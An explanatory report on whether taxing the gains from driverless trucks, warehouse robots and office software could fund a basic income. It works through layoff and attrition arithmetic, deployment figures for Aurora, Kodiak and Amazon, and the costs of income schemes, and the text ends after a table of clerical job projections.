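# Paying for a basic income by taxing the gains from automated driving, warehousing and clerical work

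## The scenario and the questions that decide it

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no test of income and no duty to work. The Basic Income Earth Network's *About basic income* defines it as a payment made regularly, in cash, to individuals rather than households, to everyone, and without conditions. The idea long predates the current worry about AI. The economist Milton Friedman proposed a close relative of it in 1962, and Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in favour of a guaranteed income in 1967. Anxiety about automation is now one of the main reasons for basic income's popularity, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

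In the automation scenario, driverless trucks, warehouse robots and office software take over the work of drivers, warehouse staff and clerks. Those workers find no job as good as the one they lost. The savings go to company owners and a fairly small group of highly paid people. Voters see this and demand that the government tax the gains. A law then passes that uses the tax to pay everyone a basic income, and the payment does what its supporters promised.

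### How the chain can break

Every step in that story is a separate claim, and any of them can fail while the rest hold.

Automation may arrive late or replace only part of the work. Even if it arrives on time, it may not cause mass unemployment. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models Britain, finds that unemployment can be manageable or massive, depending on how quickly new tasks replace the automated ones. Drivers may lose their jobs for good while competition makes trucking companies pass the savings on to shoppers through cheaper freight, leaving little extra profit to tax. Or the profits may be large but booked abroad, as those of AI companies are in the British model, where Britain can afford its safety net only if its taxes reach them.

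The plan can also fail for political reasons alone. Angry voters may prefer jobs, or a ban on the machines, to a monthly payment. They may reject a basic income in a referendum, as Swiss voters did in 2016 by 77% to 23%. A basic income that passes may still be too small to make up for a driver's lost wage.

A scenario with many steps is less likely than it seems when told as a story. This one has five: people lose work to automation, they don't find equally good jobs, the gains stay at the top, the public demands taxes on those gains, and a basic income passes and works. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7 to the fifth power). At 90 per cent for each step, the chance rises to about 59 per cent.

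If a step in this scenario fails, that counts against this route to a basic income and any plan that depends on it for revenue, but not against basic income in general. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* notes that Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from oil money since 1982.

### Where the story came from

The trucking version of the story spread with a 2015 essay by Scott Santens, an American writer who campaigns for basic income. Santens told Canadian members of parliament in 2018 that the essay grew out of a conversation on a drive from Louisiana to Florida, and mentioned being neither a programmer nor a truck driver (testimony published as *Here's what I said about automated vehicles and basic income*).

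In *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, Santens started with a trucking-industry count of 3.5 million professional drivers and added 5.2 million people who work in the industry without driving. Including workers at the restaurants and motels where drivers stop, and in the small towns where those workers spend their pay, Santens estimated that "well over 10 million" workers depend at least partly on drivers' incomes. Drivers earned about $40,000 a year, mostly without a college degree, so they would lose one of the last middle-class jobs open to them. Santens compared the result to Glenrio, Texas, which emptied when an interstate highway replaced Route 66. Businesses bypassed by a new road could move closer to it, but relocating would not help businesses that lost their customers to driverless trucks.

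The essay's count of affected workers combines people who would lose their jobs with people whose work is only connected to the jobs being automated. A company that runs driverless trucks still needs people to load, repair and dispatch them, and roadside restaurants also serve many people who aren't truckers. The essay's discussion of towns is more original but harder to check, because the harm there would appear as lost shifts and closed diners rather than as workers directly replaced by machines.

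Santens mostly collected other people's forecasts of when self-driving vehicles would arrive. Sergey Brin of Google thought they could be legal in enough places by 2017. Morgan Stanley expected full autonomy by 2022 and mass adoption by 2026. Santens himself expected massive disruption to begin between 2020 and 2030, perhaps as early as 2025. Most American states now allow driverless trucks, but California issued its first permits even to test them only in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Aurora, the leading developer of driverless highway trucks, had five operating in October 2025 (Transport Topics, *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, 2025) and 25 the following July (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*,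 2026). The early dates were wrong by years, but the disruption Santens expected could still begin by 2030.

The reason for the delay matters more than the delay itself. Santens held that the law was the only real barrier, and that trucks would come before cars because highways are simpler than city streets. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes nearly the reverse. A heavy truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop, so a rare mistake can be catastrophic. Several start-ups closed or gave up on highways. One problem that held Aurora back was how to put out warning lights when a truck broke down with nobody in the cab.

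Andy Stern, who had led the 2.2-million-member Service Employees International Union, gave the argument political backing in *Raising the Floor* (2016), written with Lee Kravitz. He told BuzzFeed News that driverless trucks would be the "tipping point". He counted 3.5 million drivers and another 6.8 million people in trades that depend on them, such as car repair and rest stops, and thought perhaps two or three million people would lose their jobs. Stern expected some wealthy people to accept a basic income for the sake of stability. In his view, the usual remedies, such as public works and a higher minimum wage, were worth having but too small.

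Stern and Kravitz (2016), in *Here's Why Everyone Should Get a Basic Income*, an extract from their book, describe an income for every US citizen with no obligation to work. According to *Money for Nothing*, a Columbia Business School article on the book, the income would be $1,000 a month and could cost more than $2.5 trillion a year. Stern would pay for it, according to the same article, by ending all or most of 126 federal welfare programmes. He was more careful in an interview with The American Prospect (2016). He said that food stamps and unemployment insurance might go, but Social Security and health care would stay. He did not think it was "just about taxing the rich", and said much of the money should come from new taxes on consumption, financial transactions, carbon and assets.

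The two texts that made this scenario popular largely leave out the tax now at its centre, on high earners and corporations. Santens's essay names no tax. Andrew Yang, who took the idea into the 2020 presidential campaign, chose a value-added tax, which shoppers largely pay. A plan to tax high earners and corporations therefore cannot take its funding details from these earlier versions.

### The terms, with small sums

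Means-tested aid goes only to people who can prove they need it. Stern, a welfare caseworker in the 1970s, remembered telling applicants to show that they had looked for three jobs, accept a home visit and prove that they had no other income. A basic income drops these checks, so it also pays everyone who would have failed them.

A negative income tax sits in between. The government sets an income level, pays people below it a fraction of their shortfall, and taxes people above it. Friedman pointed out that this can come to exactly the same thing as a basic income, in an example that the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) quotes. Pay everyone 1,000 and tax all earnings at 20 per cent, or set the level at 5,000 and apply 20 per cent both above and below it. For earnings of Y, the first scheme leaves a person with a gain of 1,000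 − 0.2Y. The second gives 0.2 × (5,000 − Y), which is the same number. Here it is for an imaginary country of four people:

| Earnings | Basic income received | Tax paid at 20% | Net result | Under a negative income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | receives 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | +600 | receives 600 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | neither pays nor receives |
| 13,000 | 1,000 | 2,600 | −1,600 | pays 1,600 |
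| **Total: 20,000** | **4,000** | **4,000** | **0** | **1,600 paid in and out** |

The gross cost of the basic income is 4,000, the payment times the number of people who get it. The net cost is 1,600, which is the gross cost minus what recipients pay back in the tax that funds it, up to the 1,000 each received. Real estimates show a similar gap. In *The Relative Cost of a Universal Basic Income*, Harvey estimated that ending official poverty in the United States in 2002 would have taken $1.69 trillion of extra government spending through a basic income and $826 billion through an equivalent negative income tax, with the same effect on incomes and incentives to work.

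Some economists conclude that sending money to the well-off only to tax it back is pointless. The Niskanen Center's *Universal Basic Income Is Just a Negative Income Tax* describes their objection that some money is lost whenever a government moves it around, so it is better to move less. Taxing only the winners from automation would also raise the net cost, which is low only when taxes are broad enough that ordinary recipients pay back much of their own payment. If the richest person in the table paid the whole 4,000, at a rate of about 31 per cent, the other three would keep their full 1,000 and the net cost would rise from 1,600 to 3,000. A low net cost quoted for such a plan may therefore assume a broader tax than the plan proposes.

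Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do. Displacement is the loss of a job because the technology now does them. If a new program could do half the work of each of ten clerks in an office, exposure is 50 per cent on the day the program goes on sale, but displacement is zero. If the company buys it and the workload stays the same, five clerks are enough. If three of the ten retire that year, the company lays off two. If cheaper paperwork doubles the demand for paperwork, it lays off no one. Even a small task can limit displacement. Putting out warning lights is a tiny part of a truck driver's job, but it helped keep drivers in the job.

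Writers on basic income often don't distinguish between how much work could be automated and how many people would lose their jobs. The Columbia Business School article supports Stern's forecast with a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate 45 per cent of the work Americans do, and with an Oxford study that put 47 per cent of jobs at risk. It treats these figures as roughly matching, although the first is a share of work, the second is a share of jobs, and neither is a count of people laid off.

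The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines the labour share of income as workers' pay divided by the value of what they and their machines produce. A trucking company that produces $100 of services and pays $60 in wages has a labour share of 60 per cent. If driverless trucks cut the wage bill to $30 and prices don't change, the share falls to 30 per cent and the owners have $30 more. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the U.S. labour share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) link the recent decline to AI, which has let many companies delay or reduce hiring. But the share began falling long before today's AI, so the kind of automation in the scenario cannot explain the whole decline. The measure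 also misses any shift of income from drivers to star engineers, because it counts both groups' pay as labour income.

### The case for the path, and the case against

The best argument for taxing the gains and paying everyone is that the payment works as insurance. Nobody can say how far displacement will go, and Stern suggested having the system ready and adjusting the amount as things get better or worse. A payment to everyone would also reach people a narrower scheme would miss, such as a motel cleaner in a truck-stop town who loses shifts because of driverless trucks but could never prove that a machine took the job. And if income moves from wages to profits, a government that relies on taxing wages will run short of money just when more people need help. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that in Britain, income tax alone would leave the public finances weak, while a levy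 on digital business and a withholding tax on money leaving the country would pay for the support.

But a basic income is poorly matched to the loss. On Santens's figures, replacing the full wages of all 3.5 million drivers would cost $140 billion a year. Stern's basic income had a gross cost of $2.5 trillion, about eighteen times as much, and would give each driver $12,000 in place of $40,000. Using the net cost would narrow the gap but not close it. Even the Columbia article says milder policies would probably be enough if automation harmed only trucking and the trades around it. Owners might also move their capital abroad to escape the tax, which is why *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* says international coordination is likely to be necessary.

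Liu's *Beyond Redistribution* raises a different objection, about power. It argues that a basic income treats automation as inevitable and compensates people afterwards, while the companies that choose which jobs to automate keep the machines, the data and the decisions. On this view, a basic income suits the AI executives who recommend it and may even encourage them to automate, since the state pays the compensation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion using a formal model, in which a basic income doesn't change a company's incentive to automate each task. Liu still accepts that the money would help people who lose their income.

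Much of this quarrel is about scale. If the losses stop at a few occupations, paying every adult is an expensive way to reach the people who were hurt; if they spread across most kinds of work, it becomes hard to say who was not. A judge of the plan therefore has to begin with the jobs, and then take the questions in this order:

1. How many truck drivers will companies lay off, and by when, once retirements and ordinary job changes have absorbed part of the fall?
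2. How many jobs will go in warehouses and offices, where machines often take over some of the tasks and leave the rest?
3. Will the workers under threat want a basic income, or would they rather have something else?
4. If enough people want it, can that support get through elections and legislatures and become law?
5. Whom and what should the government tax, and who ends up poorer once companies have adjusted prices, wages and addresses?
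6. Should the tax also slow automation down, or only collect from it?
7. How large a payment will the revenue support each year, gross and net?
8. What do unconditional payments do to the work and incomes of the people who get them?
9. Would the same money do more for displaced workers as wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of a pay cut after a layoff, as a public guarantee of a job, or as some other form of help?

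## Estimating how many truck drivers will be laid off

An estimate of layoffs starts with the number of people who do the work today. Multiply that by the share of the work machines can do, and divide by the number of years companies will take to adopt them. The result is the number of jobs that disappear each year. Then subtract the drivers who would have left anyway and any new driving jobs that come from growth in freight:

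layoffs per year = (drivers × share automated ÷ years of adoption) − drivers who leave each year − new driving jobs each year

If the answer is zero or less, companies can shrink their workforce by not replacing the people who go.

The number of layoffs depends on how quickly driverless trucks replace drivers. Suppose there are 2 million drivers, 5 per cent of whom, or 100,000, retire or change occupation each year. Driverless trucks replace 300,000 drivers, or 15 per cent, and freight stays flat. If this happens over ten years, 30,000 jobs disappear each year, and companies still need to hire 70,000 new drivers annually. If it happens over two years, 150,000 jobs disappear each year, 50,000 more than attrition can absorb, so companies lay off about 50,000 drivers a year.

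Official figures suggest that attrition is higher than 5 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects 237,600 openings a year between 2024 and 2034. Only about 9,000 of these come from job growth, which totals 89,300 over the decade. The other 229,000 or so replace drivers who leave the occupation, roughly 10 per cent of the workforce each year. At that rate, even the two-year case would require no layoffs in aggregate.

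The 5 per cent rate is still worth running as a cautious case, because drivers leave for other occupations when those occupations are hiring, and in the automation scenario warehouses and offices are cutting staff at the same time. The bureau's growth projection is for jobs, not tonnes of freight, so it already includes whatever automation the bureau expected. Adding that growth and then subtracting driverless trucks separately may count the same trucks twice. Cheaper freight should also lead to more being shipped, but driverless trucks can carry the extra loads on the highway part of the trip.

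### Which drivers to count

Published counts of American truck drivers range from about 1.8 million to 3.6 million, mainly because they cover different people. For highway freight, the right starting point is the number of heavy and tractor-trailer drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts this at 2,062,040 in May 2025, based on a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed. The bureau's 2024 count, which includes the self-employed, was 2,235,100.

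The larger totals also include 983,300 light-truck drivers and 409,180 driver/sales workers, who sell goods as well as deliver them. Both groups mostly deliver locally. Together with heavy-truck drivers, they come to 3,454,520 employees, close to the 3.5 million in Santens's forecast. Adding about 156,000 self-employed heavy-truck drivers brings the total to 3.6 million. Figures near 1.8 million are usually counts of heavy-truck drivers from the 2010s, when there were fewer of them.

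Another common mistake is to count the trucking industry's employees instead of truck drivers. Trucking companies employed about 1.47 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but in 2025 only 900,880 of their workers drove heavy trucks. The rest included mechanics, supervisors and people who move freight by hand. The industry count also leaves out more than half of all heavy-truck drivers, who work for wholesalers, manufacturers, builders and other businesses that run their own trucks.

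### Which driving a machine can do

The sociologist Steve Viscelli (2020) spent three years discussing self-driving trucks with developers, carriers, drivers and union officials. He concluded that the drivers most vulnerable to automation are those in the long-distance "truckload" business, who carry full trailers 400 to 500 miles at a time, mostly on interstate highways. There were roughly 200,000 of them, about a tenth of today's heavy-truck drivers. He thought petrol tankers, which cover few miles in a day and need careful loading and unloading, would probably never be driverless.

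His figure of 200,000 measures exposure to automation and includes no date or rate of adoption. It could also be too low. Aurora is focusing on very long trips for now, but its president told NPR in *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* that this was a business decision, not a technical limit, and that the company would eventually automate most driving.

In what Viscelli calls the exit-to-exit model, a person drives the trailer from a warehouse to a lot beside the interstate. A driverless tractor takes it to another lot, where a second person picks it up for delivery. Each load needs two drivers and three trucks instead of one of each, with extra stops for inspection and for coupling and uncoupling the trailer. People still drive on city streets, handle loading docks, secure the cargo and check the trailer.

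Automating most of a job's hours can still leave some work for people. Suppose a long-haul driver spends 45 hours a week on the highway and 15 on local driving, loading and inspection. Automating the highway driving removes three quarters of the work. For every four such drivers, 60 hours of local work remain, enough for one full-time job if the hours are all in the same city. If they are spread across four cities, companies may need four part-time drivers or give the work to local drivers they already employ.

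A driverless truck is worth more than the wage it saves, because federal limits on working hours don't apply to it. A human driver may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, must then take 10 hours off, and may work no more than 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight. Fort Worth to Phoenix, one of Aurora's routes, is about 1,000 miles. At an average of 60 miles an hour, the driving takes nearly 17 hours, so a lone driver needs about 27 hours with the compulsory rest. A driverless truck needs only the driving time plus fuel stops. Some companies already avoid the rest stop by paying two drivers who take turns sleeping.

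Aurora's prices give an idea of how much carriers could save by automating their trucks. The company aims to charge more than $2 a mile for a full service that includes the truck, and more than 85 cents a mile when customers own the trucks and subscribe only to the driving system, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. A human driver costs roughly $1 a mile, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* (2026). Carriers that subscribe could therefore save up to 15 cents a mile, or about $30,000 a year on a truck that covers 200,000 miles, before counting any saving from needing fewer trucks to move the same freight. Competition will determine whether carriers keep that money or pass it on to their customers.

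### What is on the road in late 2026

Aurora started commercial runs without a driver in Texas in the spring of 2025. Within a couple of weeks Paccar, which made the trucks, asked it to put an observer back in the cab. In July 2026 Aurora launched its second-generation trucks, which are made by International and run without an observer (TTNews, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). On some longer routes a roadside assistance worker may still ride in the back seat to deal with breakdowns.

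Aurora passed 100,000 driverless miles in October 2025, according to StatementDog's *Aurora Innovation Inc (AUR) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of its earnings call. Paxton gives 440,000 miles by June 2026, which would take a driver who covers 100,000 miles a year a little over four years. Aurora had an observer in the cab for most of those miles, so its "driverless" trucks saved hardly any labour until this summer. The company lists ten routes, apparently counting each direction separately. They link Dallas with Houston and Laredo, and Fort Worth, El Paso and Phoenix with one another.

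Aurora had 25 trucks operating in July, only a handful of them second-generation, but it wants 200 trucks by the end of December. Roush, the firm that fits the equipment, plans to reach an annual rate of 1,000 trucks by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). In April, Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large Iowa carrier, signed a memorandum of understanding to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028. Such a memorandum is usually a statement of intent rather than a firm order.

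Kodiak, a rival, has more trucks running with no one aboard, but in an easier setting. At the end of June, 35 of them were working in the Permian Basin oilfield, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). In September, Kodiak AI (2026) promised to start driverless long-haul service on the highway before the end of the year. The company measures its readiness by its progress on a safety case, the body of evidence that the trucks can operate safely. It considered 84 per cent of the case complete in February and 93 per cent at the end of August, and at the same pace it would reach 100 per cent in January 2027. The first route is Dallas–Houston, where an observer was still riding along in late September, though not taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul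 freight* (2026) described the company as still nearing its highway debut on December 1.

Aurora's revenue forecast offers a way to convert these fleet sizes into jobs. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, which at $2 a mile means 200,000 miles per truck. If a human driver averages 100,000 miles a year, which is within the legal limits, each driverless truck does the highway work of two people. The last column compares the resulting number of jobs with the roughly 229,000 heavy-truck drivers who leave the occupation each year.

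| Trucks | Drivers' work replaced | Share of one year's attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora's target for the end of 2026: 200 | 400 | 0.2% |
| Hirschbach's planned purchase over two years: 500 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Roush's planned rate: 1,000 a year | 2,000 a year | 0.9% |
| Needed to automate 300,000 jobs in ten years: 15,000 a year | 30,000 a year | 13% |
| Needed to automate 300,000 jobs in two years: 75,000 a year | 150,000 a year | 66% |

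Even the ten-year case would require fifteen times Roush's planned output, and the two-year case would require seventy-five times. National layoffs on the scale that Santens and Stern described are therefore very unlikely in the next two or three years, however capable the software becomes, because enough trucks would still have to be built.

Output could rise quickly after that. Roush refits finished trucks, while Volvo and Paccar plan to install the system on their own assembly lines. Volvo intends to begin driverless operations in early 2027. Aurora expects a partner to start making a cheaper third generation of the hardware later that year. Paccar's chief executive said in July that the company has no plans yet to take drivers out, according to Transport Topics.

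Aurora also has a strong reason to grow fast. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, and spent $211 million on research and development. At 85 cents a mile, a truck that runs 200,000 miles a year brings in $170,000, so the company would need about 5,000 subscribed trucks to pay for research and development at the current rate. It held nearly $1.2 billion at the end of June, after using $225 million in three months. Unless its fleet reaches the thousands fairly soon, Aurora will need more money from investors.

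### The reply that drivers are scarce

Aurora responds to fears about layoffs by saying there are already too few drivers. Its president told NPR that anyone driving a truck today will be in demand until they choose to retire. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) reported in October that businesses that ship goods also describe an acute shortage of drivers.

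The usual evidence is turnover, which has averaged above 90 per cent a year at large long-haul fleets for more than two decades, according to a report for Congress that NPR cites. The American Trucking Associations, which represents the carriers, blames a driver shortage that lets drivers move from job to job. Drivers blame low pay, bad schedules, and a lack of places to park or use a toilet.

An estimate of layoffs should subtract only the share of drivers who leave the occupation altogether, which is about 10 per cent. The turnover rate of 90 per cent also counts drivers who move from one carrier to another, which does not change the number of people looking for driving jobs. Subtracting that rate would lead to the conclusion that no pace of automation could ever cause a layoff.

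High turnover lets trucking companies cut jobs without laying anyone off. A fleet of 1,000 drivers with 90 per cent turnover fills about 900 vacancies a year, so it can replace hundreds of drivers with machines by hiring fewer people. Drivers who quit other companies, expecting to find work within a week as usual, then find fewer openings, but layoff counts don't include them. Drivers who still have jobs also find it harder to leave a bad employer.

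Recent pay and hiring data give the shortage claim little support. Median hourly pay for heavy-truck drivers rose about 2 per cent, from $27.62 in May 2024 to $28.19 in May 2025. The survey pools three years of responses, so it picks up changes slowly, but companies desperate for workers would normally raise pay faster than that. FreightWaves' *Up, then down* reports that trucking employment barely moved in the spring of 2026, and quotes an industry observer who thought years of weak freight rates and rising costs had made employers reluctant to hire.

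The evidence does show a shortage of people willing to do long-haul work on the present terms. By Viscelli's account, the average trucker in the 1970s earned the equivalent of more than $100,000 a year in 2020 dollars, and drivers at the companies most likely to automate now earn about half that. Deregulation in 1980 brought intense competition, and carriers began paying by the mile and not paying drivers for time spent waiting. Many of those drivers now work 90 hours a week or more. Driverless trucks would fill some of the jobs that people keep quitting, as Aurora says, which will limit layoffs in the early years. They would also remove the pressure on carriers to improve those jobs.

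Some drivers want to keep making long trips. Mike Bradshaw, a Texas member of the Teamsters union who hauls new cars, told NPR that he looks for runs of thousands of miles because union pay and protected rest make them the profitable ones. Some Teamsters contracts require a person in the cab of any autonomous truck, but the union has had less success getting this requirement passed into law.

### Where the losses would fall, and what they would do to pay

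A cement-truck driver who retires in Ohio doesn't open a place for a long-haul driver in rural Oklahoma, but the national calculation counts every departure as an opening for any driver who loses a job. Applying the same method only to the group at risk gives a different result.

Suppose that companies automate all 200,000 truckload jobs evenly over ten years, at 20,000 a year, and that 10 per cent of the remaining truckload drivers leave annually. In the first year 20,000 drivers leave, so nobody is laid off. As the workforce shrinks, fewer drivers retire or quit, and in the tenth year only 2,000 leave and companies lay off 18,000. Over the decade, departures account for 110,000 of the lost jobs and layoffs for 90,000. If 20 per cent leave each year, which is plausible for a job that takes on so many beginners, total layoffs fall to 40,000, all in the last four years. A government that looked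 only at early layoffs would therefore underestimate later ones. The national calculation gives zero layoffs every year, because it counts the 229,000 drivers who leave the occupation as a whole annually.

The location of automated routes is a poor guide to where laid-off drivers live. Aurora's routes all run through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, but long-haul drivers spend weeks away from home and may live in another state. Viscelli expects rural drivers to lose work as the remaining jobs concentrate around cities, where people would still move trailers between warehouses and the highway. Aid that went only to places along the automated highways would therefore miss many of the drivers who needed it.

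A laid-off driver may well find another job quickly but earn much less. Heavy-truck drivers earned an average of $59,710 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and light-truck drivers $48,770. At those averages, a driver who moves from highway freight to local deliveries loses almost $11,000 a year, or 18 per cent. Moving to a job loading freight by hand, which paid an average of $42,260, would mean a loss of 29 per cent. If tens of thousands of drivers switch to local deliveries, they could also push down pay for existing local drivers, whose own jobs were not automated.

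Pay can also fall in trucks that still carry a driver. In 2020 Viscelli thought carriers would prefer "autopilot", in which the truck drives itself on the highway while a person stays aboard for city streets, fuel and emergencies. Aurora has since chosen the opposite approach, but Paccar's position shows that autopilot is still an option. Its cost depends on whether the hours when the truck drives itself count as working time. If they do, the driver reaches the legal limit as soon as before and the carrier gains little. If they don't, the carrier can keep someone in the cab around the clock and pay for only part of the day. It can also hire less experienced people for less money, because the machine does the high-speed driving. Under those rules, trucking could become a much worse living even if no drivers were counted as displaced.

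## Estimating job losses in warehouses and offices

A driverless truck takes over a driver's whole job for part of a trip. Warehouse robots and office software more often take over part of the job for many people at once, so the number of machines says little about the number of jobs lost. An estimate has to start from how much work there is and how much of it each person can do:

jobs needed = amount of work ÷ amount one worker can handle

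If a machine lets each worker handle 25 per cent more, an employer with the same amount of work needs 20 per cent fewer people. If the work also grows by 25 per cent, the employer needs as many people as before. Nobody loses a job, but the employer would have hired more people without the machine. Much of the argument about warehouses is about these jobs that were never created.

### Which warehouse tasks still need hands

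Amazon runs some of the most automated warehouses in the United States. *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026), written for Supply Chain Dive, describes a July 2026 tour of a building in Kent, Washington, where about 3,500 employees can process more than a million items a day.

Receiving is still manual at Amazon's warehouses. Staff unload trucks and put the goods on a conveyor belt. Amazon's page about public warehouse tours describes workers taking products off trailers by forklift or stacking them on pallets by hand.

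Robots now do almost all the moving of goods around the building. Low, flat machines called Hercules carry whole shelving units to people standing at workstations. Before Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012, workers walked miles a day between fixed shelves. A few employees now restart stalled robots and clear fallen items from their path.

Storing and picking both depend on grasping objects of every shape, which is much harder to automate than carrying a standard shelf across a flat floor. In Kent, people put each item on the shelf and take it off again, guided by a projected light. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which has a sense of touch, can do both jobs, but *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that it was in only a couple of buildings, where it handled the top and bottom shelves of four-shelf units and people did the rest. Fortune (2024) reported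 that an arm called Sparrow, at Amazon's newer warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, can grasp items from a range of 200 million products.

People and machines share the packing. In Kent, a machine measures single items and wraps them in the right amount of material. People pack orders with several items, while software picks the box size and a dispenser cuts the tape. Loading is manual. At a warehouse in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, robots bring packages to the dock doors and people put them on the truck.

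A robot's launch is weak evidence that it will stay in use. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by late February, according to an update to the company's announcement, Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

Automation also creates some jobs. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises Business Insider's account of a visit to a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots work and employees do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. In 2025, Shreveport had more than 160 robot technicians, only about 8 per cent of its 2,000 employees. Their pay started at $24.45 an hour, a quarter more than the $19.50 starting wage of ordinary hourly staff.

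For everyone else, the work changes, partly for the better. Research in the *ILR Review*, summarised in IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones, but 77 per cent more minor injuries from repetitive movement.

### Amazon and the jobs it never creates

Amazon has more than a million robots and more than 1.5 million employees. In the third quarter of 2025 it sold 11 per cent more items than a year earlier with 1.7 per cent more employees, according to EcommerceBytes. If its workforce had grown as fast as its unit sales, Amazon would have employed about 144,000 more people. Robots account for only part of that gap, because the headcount includes office and cloud-computing staff and leaves out contractors and temporary workers.

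In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents. The article, reposted as *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, described a plan to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Executives had told the board they hoped to keep the American workforce of almost 1.2 million from growing even if Amazon sold twice as many products by 2033, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75 per cent of operations.

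Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport needed a quarter fewer workers in 2024 than it would have without automation, and the company expected the difference to reach about half in 2026. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. It estimated that the programme would cost less than $10 billion and save $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027.

Amazon said that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company, and that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holidays. Its head of operations said that savings from automation had long paid for new jobs elsewhere, such as at rural delivery depots. Its chief robotics technologist had earlier told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 employees would have at least that many in future, because robots lead to more orders and therefore more errors for people to fix.

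D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon raised its holiday hiring figure to 300,000 in 2026. This is weak evidence about permanent jobs, because a company can cut them while hiring more seasonal workers. Amazon would not say how many of the 2025 positions were permanent. The number of staff per site is more informative. A Wall Street Journal analysis found it at its lowest in 16 years, though Amazon has also opened many small delivery stations that never needed large crews.

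The 600,000 figure is an estimate of avoided hires, not a forecast of layoffs. It compares Amazon's planned staffing with what the company would need to sell twice as much using older methods, so it depends heavily on the sales forecast. If Amazon equipped itself to double its sales with the same staff, but sales grew by only half, it would need a quarter fewer people than it has now and the avoided hires would become job cuts.

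Automation can eliminate existing jobs and prevent new ones from being created, as a warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, shows. Amazon is refitting the building, which had roughly 4,000 workers. According to an internal analysis, it would then process 10 per cent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. Handling the extra items without robots would have required about 4,400 workers, while the refitted site could need as few as 2,800. The difference of 1,600 consists of 1,200 existing jobs and 400 that would have been added. Amazon stressed that the final number could change and planned to shrink the workforce through attrition, without layoffs. If 30 per cent of the staff leave in a year, a modest rate for warehouse work, and are not replaced, the site can make the whole reduction in 12 months without dismissing anyone.

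The losses fall on job applicants. The Times spoke to a 28-year-old man living near Stone Mountain who had passed Amazon's first screening. He had not seen a job listed there for five months, although he used a tool that refreshed the hiring page every ten seconds, and he did not know about the plan. An applicant like him has no severance pay or former colleagues to protest with, and can't show that a robot took the job.

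Slower hiring weakens the political pressure the automation scenario relies on, because it is hard to see. A mass layoff happens on a known date, eliminates a known number of jobs and draws a crowd outside the gates. Voters may therefore be less angry about slower hiring than they would be if the same number of jobs were lost in layoffs. Amazon's documents also discussed ways to soften the reaction, such as saying "advanced technology" instead of "automation" and taking part in parades and toy drives. The company said that it did not insist on particular words and that its community work had nothing to do with automation.

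### Four kinds of office work

A company can adopt office software without rebuilding a warehouse or waiting for trucks. Within weeks, it can give every clerk in the building an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps using other software. The more common obstacles are old computer systems, errors, and the question of who is responsible for the errors.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to fall in all four main clerical groups. The figures here are rounded, and pay is the median for May 2024.

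| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change, 2024–34 | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2.8 million | −5% | $43,000 |
| General office clerks | 2.6 million | −7% | $44,000 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.6 million | −6% | $49,000 |
| Data entry keyers | 150,000 | about −25% | $40,000 |

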